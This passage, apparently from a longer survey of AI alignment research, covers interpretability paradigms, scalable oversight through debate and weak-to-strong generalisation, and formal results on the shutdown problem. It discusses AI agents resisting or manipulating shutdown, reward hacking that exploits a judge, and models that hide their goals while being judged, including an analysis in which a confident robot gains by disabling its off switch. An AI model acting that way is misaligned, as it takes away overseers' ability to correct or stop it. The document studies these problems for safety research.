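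Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) explained Anthropic's own change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update*. His team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how those interact, but it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to see what the written reasoning leaves out. They also need to investigate the causes of real incidents. A complete account of a network has proved difficult to produce, whereas translating its activity into text looks tractable, though not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

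Both companies abandoned superposition for reasons other than a refutation, and some of the work continues. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still call sparse autoencoders a valuable tool, and the October updates describe an improvement to a method that reads concepts out of a layer with a single linear map. That method treats concepts as directions, as the superposition hypothesis does, but doesn't require a complete list of them.

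### Did interpretability already have a paradigm?

Sharkey argues that interpretability never lacked a paradigm. It took almost all its ideas from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things, that a representation can spread over many neurons, and that representations can overlap. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed what individual neurons in a cat's brain do by finding the images that excite them most, and interpretability researchers do much the same with artificial neurons. Neuroscientists also knew about polysemantic neurons, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps as early as 1998.

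On this account, superposition started only a "wave", a small paradigm within the larger one. In the first wave, from about 2012, researchers found interpretable structure in networks, but polysemantic neurons led to a crisis. The second wave began with Elhage and colleagues' toy model and entered its own crisis around 2025. Sharkey hopes a third may come from breaking up a network's weights instead of its activity, but says the methods are not ready.

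He adds, though, that interpretability could validly count as preparadigmatic if you see it as part of machine learning, since it has had to fight for acceptance there and establish an agreed set of facts and practices. He considers both views legitimate and says the choice between them is subjective.

Adam Shai, a researcher who replied to the essay, agreed that the field had drawn on neuroscience but doubted that the word "preparadigmatic" matters much. He guessed that people who use it mostly mean that the field currently has no good paradigm, and asked what anyone should do differently if Sharkey is right. Sharkey wasn't sure that his point affects what anyone should do. A forum user called TsviBT wanted a replacement word for a field with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. When someone suggested saying that the field "lacks good paradigms", TsviBT answered that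 such fields have enough in common to need a name. Another commenter thought some of the parallels with neuroscience were superficial, since scientists in every field switch things off to see what happens.

Sharkey defines a paradigm as a set of concepts, methods and standards, which is broader than a concrete achievement that people copy. He is probably right that the field has inherited a paradigm in this broad sense. But Kuhn came to think that every early school has one, so inheriting one doesn't make a field mature. Hubel and Wiesel's work is a better candidate for a concrete achievement to copy, though as Sharkey says, the tradition that followed it has not made a huge amount of progress in explaining brains.

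### Who else changed their work?

Within interpretability, superposition met most of Kuhn's criteria for a paradigm. The toy model and the first dictionaries were specific pieces of work that other researchers could copy, and they gave the field several years of problems to work on. The theory was weaker on prediction. It correctly predicted that dictionaries would contain interpretable features, but it gave no reliable way to tell in advance which concepts a dictionary would capture, split or miss.

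The theory also did little to unite alignment, because polysemantic neurons were an acute problem mainly for people trying to interpret neurons. Someone studying an ideal agent, or a scheme for judging a stronger model's answers, could ignore them. Even among people who think about networks, not everyone found such neurons puzzling. A commenter on *We have strong evidence that interesting semantic features exist in superposition*, who had a background in mathematics, wrote that it was more surprising that single neurons ever match single concepts.

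Some outsiders did take up the superposition hypothesis. In 2024 the computer scientists Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved lower limits on the number of neurons a network needs to compute with overlapping features. Their work builds on the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that any rival school of alignment changed direction.

The experimenters who study misalignment in real models come closest. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other tools. Researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to look for "personas" inside misbehaving models. But these researchers wanted to find hidden objectives before they had sparse autoencoders, and they can switch to a better tool when one appears. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version of the hidden-objective test, automated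 investigators did better with text translations than with the earlier methods, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

If Cammarata turned out to be completely right, many papers on sparse autoencoders would lose their main justification, and their authors would need a new account of what the dictionaries contain. Someone using a dictionary to investigate a model would have to check whether the dictionary still worked, and could carry on if it did. Schemes for overseeing stronger models would need almost no revision.

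## A working demonstration: overseeing systems more capable than their overseers

Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The method fails when people can't tell which answer is better. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code does what the user asked, whether the model describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run. If people gave feedback anyway, they would be rewarding code that looks right to them.

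Several schools have reason to care about this problem. Experimenters can't measure how often a model misbehaves unless they can recognise bad answers, and people who fear a takeover don't want overseers to misunderstand a harmful plan and approve it. The surveys suggest that alignment researchers share the similar problem of how to tell whether a capable model is deceiving people.

Researchers in scalable oversight could solve the problem of overseeing more capable systems with a demonstration. They would give a method to supervisors who can't do a task and show that the supervisors can then judge work on it correctly. Members of other schools could accept the result without first accepting a theory of how networks store concepts.

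### Debate

The method with the most theory behind it is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each system for winning.

In their example, two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only a small question about passports, rather than compare every destination in the world. This method assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues say people must test in each setting.

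They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Replace the human judge with a program *H* that has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The problems *H* can solve unaided make up the class P. If an AI may hand *H* an answer to check, *H* can decide any problem in the larger class NP. An example is whether a huge sudoku has a solution, since a completed grid is easy to check. Now let Bob reply to Alice. Alice wins on question *q* if

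∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is a statement *x* she can make such that, for all of Bob's possible replies *y*, the judge sides with her. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for all". If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, perfect play lets *H* decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Nearly all complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

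Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which.

| Range | Alice's claim | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
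| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that each split adds up and that 15 is 3 × 5. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 splits instead of four, and the judge would still test a single number at the end. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing to dispute.

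Their first experiment used a program that guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but couldn't lie about them. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the dishonest one had to name a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the dishonest one could change its answer during the game.

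### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest debater might need to simulate an exponential number of steps. They designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, even if the liar uses exponentially many. But a debater has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, whereas the original idea was to examine only one branch.

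Debates that do examine one branch have a different weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can divide an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can find the false one. Bob may be sure that Alice's argument is wrong somewhere without knowing where, whereas in the prime-counting game he always knew which half to dispute. Such arguments arose spontaneously in earlier experiments.

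*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into claims. Bob, the estimator, only says how probable each one is. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that she can't find it either, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she has no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can follow this strategy with not much more computation than Alice uses.

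The drawback this time is that some correct arguments lose. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims all to be true. If each claim is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely. If each is 99% likely, the conclusion is only 37% likely, so a tiny disagreement about each claim reverses the verdict. The guarantee for honest provers covers only "stable" arguments, whose conclusions do not change much when the probabilities of their claims change slightly. When Alice has no stable argument for a true answer, she loses, which is safe but not very helpful.

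The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, so its main theorem was wrong. Three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin found the mistake, repaired the proof and became co-authors. This is a good sign by Kuhn's standards, because the problem was definite enough for other people to see that the solution had failed and fix it.

### Sandwiching

No theorem can show that people are good enough judges. Experiments might, but their results are hard to evaluate, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) explains. Scalable oversight is by definition for tasks on which people struggle to evaluate performance, so they will also struggle to evaluate whether the oversight worked.

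In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early trial in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions and could chat freely with an AI assistant. Some questions came from specialised exams. Others were about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which participants could not read in full within the five-minute limit.

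| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| The same people, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the assistant did better than people or the assistant alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and to ask about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time so that it couldn't just stay consistent with its last answer.

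The trial was small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each one because those two people beat the assistant without help, and so weren't really being sandwiched. The researchers also simplified the design by using an answer key instead of experts, and they showed participants the right answer after every question. Overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have this feedback and would have to work out for themselves when their method had become reliable.

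### One adviser or two

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most impressive experimental results. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they couldn't see. Two models that could see the story each argued for a different answer, and software marked which of their quotations came from the text. For comparison, other judges questioned a single model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

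The useful figure is the share of the gap between an unaided judge and an expert that each method closes:

share closed = (accuracy with help − accuracy alone) / (expert accuracy − accuracy alone)

For human judges with a debate, this is (88 − 60) / (89 − 60), or 97%.

| Judge | Alone | One adviser | Debate | Expert | Closed by adviser | Closed by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% | 62% | 97% |
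| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% | 13% | 63% |

The 97% figure is too high. It relies on an expert score of 89% from an earlier study, but Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so they expect experts to score above 89% on them. If experts scored 100%, debate would close 70% of the gap and a single adviser would close 45%.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating 16 arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while a more persuasive lone adviser made them less accurate. Training models to win a judge's approval will make them more persuasive, so this result is probably more important than the 88%.

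But the debaters had verified quotations, just as the debaters in the digit experiment had pixels they couldn't fake. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

### When nothing is hidden

Superhuman systems may reason better than their judges as well as know things their judges don't. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, science, logic and questions about images, with language models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task, but the adviser was wrong half the time and so was easy to beat. A judge answering alone is a harder comparison. Against that baseline, debate generally helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, but it helped a little or not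 at all when nothing was hidden. Judges who could read the text did better than those who heard a debate about it. Much of the gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment may therefore have come from giving the judge information it lacked.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with the proposer arguing alone. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mostly because the judge stopped approving wrong solutions. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two,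 the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

This is the closest research on debate has come to Kuhn's requirement of reliable predictions with a theory that explains their limits. Before using debate, you could test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a law. The test is also difficult in practice, because you need to know the right answers to measure how good the critic is.

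Human judges may benefit more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known technologies, arranged so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are real improvements, but a coin toss would score 50%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but their significance test does not support this.

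There is also some evidence for a rival to debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers work through their disagreements together instead of trying to win. The weakest judge was 6.3% more accurate with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges were about 3% less accurate. Scalable oversight is mainly meant for weak judges, so it is not clear that debate is the best method even among scalable oversight methods.

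The experiments also don't fit the theory very well. In the theorem, a judge can decide harder problems because the debaters keep answering each other. Yet when Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, judges did about as well, and Elasky and colleagues got most of the benefit from a single critique with no rebuttals. Perhaps this is because nobody had trained these models to debate, and trained models would make better use of the later rounds. Until someone shows that, the experiments are encouraging but not yet evidence for the mechanism in the theorem, whereas Franklin experimented on the same jar that his theory described.

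### Training under a weak judge

Most of these trials only asked existing models to debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers trained models using a judge's verdicts as the reward. In ordinary training with an AI judge, the model eventually learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking, and its real accuracy collapsed. Models trained by debate reached a higher peak accuracy and stayed near it. This stability is valuable when nobody has the right answers, because nobody can then see a collapse begin and stop the training in time. Accuracy did level off below what models reached when trained directly on the correct answers, and whether the benefit extends to subjects without an answer key is still unknown. Carro and colleagues also mention 2026 work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved mathematical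 reasoning, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, took a different approach. They left the supervisor weak and measured how far a strong model could surpass it, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalisation. They trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels, and a second copy of the larger model on the correct labels to see what it was capable of. Their measure was

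performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the small teacher scores 60%, the larger student scores 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. This is probably because GPT-4 could already do the tasks and only needed to learn which one the teacher's labels were for. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. But students recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, the task in the study closest to real alignment training.

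"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges that its experiments differ from humans supervising a superhuman model. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but a superhuman model will not have been trained on text by anyone superhuman. Imitating human mistakes may also be easier for a future model than imitating a small model's mistakes was for GPT-4.

Weak-to-strong generalisation did lead to a lot of further research. The bibliography of *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) includes extensions to vision, reasoning and trustworthiness, several mathematical theories of the effect, and a paper that combines it with debate. One of the theory papers, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the main constraints are the teacher's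 quality and the training goal. Some of the newer work makes small improvements to a score. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used labels from a model with half a billion parameters to train models 14 and 28 times larger, and achieved an average result of 56.6%, compared with 55.8% for an earlier method of the same kind.

Of all the work on oversight, this looks most like something other people can copy and extend. Its weakness is that nobody can predict how much of the gap a student will recover on a new task, and the fraction recovered has ranged from almost none to almost all.

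### Who has taken it up

Debate has attracted some people from outside alignment, including the theorists who repaired the prover-estimator proof. Governments have also become interested. An Australian government department funded *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, did his part of the prover-estimator work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

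Irving also co-wrote the 2023 and 2025 papers on debate theory, which makes the spread from OpenAI to Google DeepMind to a government institute look less like three independent decisions. The Australian project is also weak evidence, because it had a grant. Machine-learning researchers had long studied how to train models on unreliable labels, so many of those who took up weak-to-strong generalisation could continue much the same kind of work. None of these papers shows people who study ideal agents or the insides of networks giving up their own problems for this one.

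### Beyond the last expert

Every experiment here depends on somebody knowing the right answers. For systems that no expert can check, the hope is to proceed in stages. People oversee a slightly stronger model, which then helps them oversee a stronger one, and so on. Errors accumulate, however. If each of three stages independently succeeds 90% of the time, all three succeed only 73% of the time.

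Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how such chains would perform. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. An overseer rated *E*ᴳ beats an opponent rated *E*ᴴ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ᴴ − *E*ᴳ)/400))

so a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured how well models of different general ability played several oversight games, including debate, where the judge is the overseer. On most of their question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. That is what one would hope for. But when they used these trends to estimate the success of overseeing a system 400 points more capable in general, the figure for debate was 51.7%, and a judge who picked a side at random would be right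 50% of the time. They expect the odds to get worse as the gap grows. They also assumed that the two debaters would really oppose each other, which advanced systems might not do.

A more basic objection from other schools is that bad answers aren't the main danger. A system with goals of its own could give excellent answers for as long as people were judging it and behave differently later. An accurate judge would reward those answers and learn nothing about the goals. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that debate isn't designed to make systems robust in new situations and that other methods would be needed too. Khan and colleagues likewise say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, since theirs had already been trained to be fairly honest. Kenton and colleagues suggest that better judging should make scheming less likely if models learn to scheme by first learning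 to exploit inaccurate rewards. Someone who thinks such goals arise in another way has no reason to be persuaded by this argument.

Defenders of this work can reply that early electrical results were also narrow, since Franklin explained one instrument and others extended the explanation later. This is a fair answer to the complaint that debate helps with only some tasks, because finding out which ones is a reasonable research problem, and Elasky and colleagues have started on it.

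This kind of demonstration is a weaker answer to the complaint about experts. Franklin's readers could check his predictions themselves, because anyone who touched a Leyden jar knew at once whether it was charged. Researchers in scalable oversight can use results from weak supervisors to predict how well stronger ones will do, and experts can check the prediction. Once systems surpass the best experts, researchers would have to trust that the trend continues, unless people could check the systems' answers later by other means.

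## A mathematical proof: results on shutdown

If people can't check a system's work, they will at least want to be able to switch it off. A capable system may have a reason to stop them, because staying on will usually help it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". This reasoning applies even to a system without a survival instinct, as long as it has a goal and understands enough to see that shutdown would interfere with that goal.

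The shutdown problem is the task of building a competent agent without this incentive. It is the simplest part of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Much of the work on it is mathematical because a theorem applies to every agent that meets its assumptions, however capable, while a demonstration covers only existing systems.

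### Adding a button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed five things they wanted from an agent with a shutdown button:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself, or get others to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

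In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The obvious design scores the agent by one utility function, *U*ᴺ, if nobody presses the button, and by another, *U*ˢ, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. If normal work is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 20, it gains by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems arise whenever the reward for shutdown is far enough from the right value. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, so a reward that was set correctly may later be wrong.

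Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the agent indifferent to the button. Soares and colleagues worked out a version that pays the agent compensation. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action *a*, the agent receives *U*ˢ plus

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ᴺ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ˢ | press, *a*]

where E means the expected, or average, value. The agent now expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not pay even a tiny cost to change the odds. When someone does press it, the agent shuts down.

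This meets the first requirement but fails the fourth. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery, and making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take slightly longer. The agent leaves that feature out, however dangerous the result, because the compensation covers whatever it loses by doing so.

The other failure is that the agent has a reason to get itself shut down whenever it receives bad news, which breaks the third requirement. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if tails, so just watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10, and the compensation would bring the score after a press up to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm,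 since that guarantees it 10.

Soares and colleagues also rejected the simpler idea of penalising deception and manipulation. An agent that still has a reason to deceive people will look for methods that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a toaster that burns bread.

Not everyone accepts the list. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) defends building systems that want to be shut down, on the grounds that such a system would switch itself off if it escaped human control, instead of doing harm. It might manipulate people into shutting it down, as Soares and colleagues had warned, but Goldstein and Robinson think this is not so serious.

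### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a different reason to leave the switch alone. The agent is a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human is *U*. It can carry out the plan without asking, which is worth E[*U*], switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

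A rational human allows the plan when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same is true of the averages, so

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. For example, suppose *U* is 10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human blocks the plan in the bad case.

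The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can become negative if the human makes mistakes. The last column below is for a human who makes the wrong choice 20% of the time.

| Robot's belief that *U* = 10 (otherwise −20) | Act | Switch off | Defer to a rational human | Defer to a human who errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
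| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

An unsure robot should defer even to this unreliable human, but a robot that is 95% sure does better by disabling the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar trade-off in a subtler model, where people err mostly when little is at stake. They think a robot is sometimes right not to defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot less sure of itself can also cause problems. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out that a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking and get little done.

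Ryan Carey made a more damaging objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game.) As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, a robot that starts with wrong beliefs about the human's values or rationality can still resist correction. In the bottom row of the table, a programming mistake makes the robot certain that its plan is worth 10 when the plan is really worth −20. The robot expects 10 from acting and 8 from asking an unreliable human, so it disables the switch in the very situation the switch was meant for.

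Soares and colleagues had a similar worry. They imagined a system that is told to maximise people's internal satisfaction and is unsure only about how to do it. Because it has no uncertainty about the goal itself, it might learn whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

### Agents with orderly preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result is about a robot built to serve a human, while Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) covers agents with any goals, as long as their preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions. One is transitivity: an agent that likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, and *Y* at least as much as *Z*, likes *X* at least as much as *Z*. Others are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers better chances of better outcomes, and has no objection to tampering with the shutdown button in itself.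 Thornley's first theorem is that such an agent will reliably try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers the outcome in which nobody does, and will reliably try to make them press it if it prefers the outcome in which they do.

An agent with no preference either way would be safe, but the second theorem shows how rarely that can happen. It adds the condition that preferences are complete, meaning that the agent either prefers one of any two options or regards them as exactly equal. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. It can find 0 to 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and within each length it prefers more facts to fewer. If it regards a short life with 3 facts as exactly equal to a long life with 2, it must prefer a short life with 4 facts to that same long life. Each short life can therefore be equal to at most one long life, so the agent must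 have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short and a long life.

The third theorem shows that an agent that will ever give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also make a sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices. This is awkward because patience is a large part of what makes an agent useful.

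Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the theorems show much about catastrophe. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something it has found, but drops it when asked. An agent might likewise prefer to stay on, yet prefer to obey a request to stop, especially since an urgent request is evidence that something has gone badly wrong. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers disaster directly from the theorems. But it relies on the agent caring enough about what people want, and alignment researchers aren't sure they can train that. Thornley thinks developers can't be confident of training in a strong, general aversion to tampering, because "button manipulation" is such a complicated concept.

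### Not caring how long you last

Thornley uses the theorems to decide which assumption to change, and chooses completeness. People's preferences often have gaps, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives an example with ice cream. You might have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. You can't represent these preferences by assigning a single number to each flavour.

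Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), meaning only between lives of the same length. Such an agent may prefer more paperclips to fewer when two lives are equally long, but it has no preference between a short life and a long one, however many paperclips each contains. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will compare risky options by adding up their value for each possible length and ignoring how likely each length is.

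Suppose an agent can pay one paperclip to make early shutdown much less likely:

| Option | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of early shutdown | Expected paperclips | Sum over lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 100 | 90% | 19 | 110 |
| Interfere with it | 9 | 99 | 10% | 90 | 108 |

An ordinary agent compares 19 with 90 and interferes with the shutdown button, while Thornley's agent compares 110 with 108 and leaves it alone. The goal of Thornley's agent is no better aligned with anyone's wishes than the ordinary agent's, but it behaves as if it were certain that it can't affect when it shuts down.

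The standard objection philosophers raise to such preferences is that a series of trades can lead some agents with gaps in their preferences to pay for what they could have had for free. Such an agent might fill the gaps to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can instead make a plan at the start and stick to it. An engineer only needs this to be possible, even if some philosophers consider it irrational.

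### Training the preference in

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers *X* to *Y* if it always chooses *X*, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. That gives engineers something to train. They repeatedly put an agent in what looks to it like the same environment, where it can choose a longer or shorter life, and reduce its reward for choosing the same length again. On the *i*th attempt the reward is

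λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

where *c*/*m* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, *k* is the number of lengths on offer, and *n* is how many times it has already chosen this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths. After choosing the long life twice, the agent has its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it does so again, and by about 1.11 if it switches. It can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is to pick a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

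After a first trial in a single small grid, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids, many of them rotated or reflected copies, and tested the networks on 200 new ones. They measured "neutrality", which is 1 when an agent is equally likely to choose either of two lengths, and "usefulness", the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects for the length it chooses. With two standard training algorithms, the networks scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness. The usefulness scores were 11% and 18% higher than for conventionally trained networks, perhaps because acting at random made the agents less likely to overfit the training grids. A language model choosing between written options scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

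A harder test let language models give something up to influence when shutdown happens. A later summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that the training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. This is encouraging because the models had not trained on that situation, but both still fall well short of Thornley's ideal agent, which would never make that trade.

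Thorstad objects that the method makes agents worse at their jobs. Even if running longer would let the agent collect a thousand more coins, it still chooses at random whether to delay shutdown. The usefulness score does not count this loss because it compares the agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Cullen and colleagues accept that expected coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "useful", but an agent that maximised them would always press the button that delays shutdown. How much the loss matters depends on how often people would want an agent to prolong its own operation without being asked.

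### Obedience first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and only then do its task. The goals' weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, the best policy is always to wait and to tell the truth, even if the human makes mistakes, a case that caused trouble for the original game.

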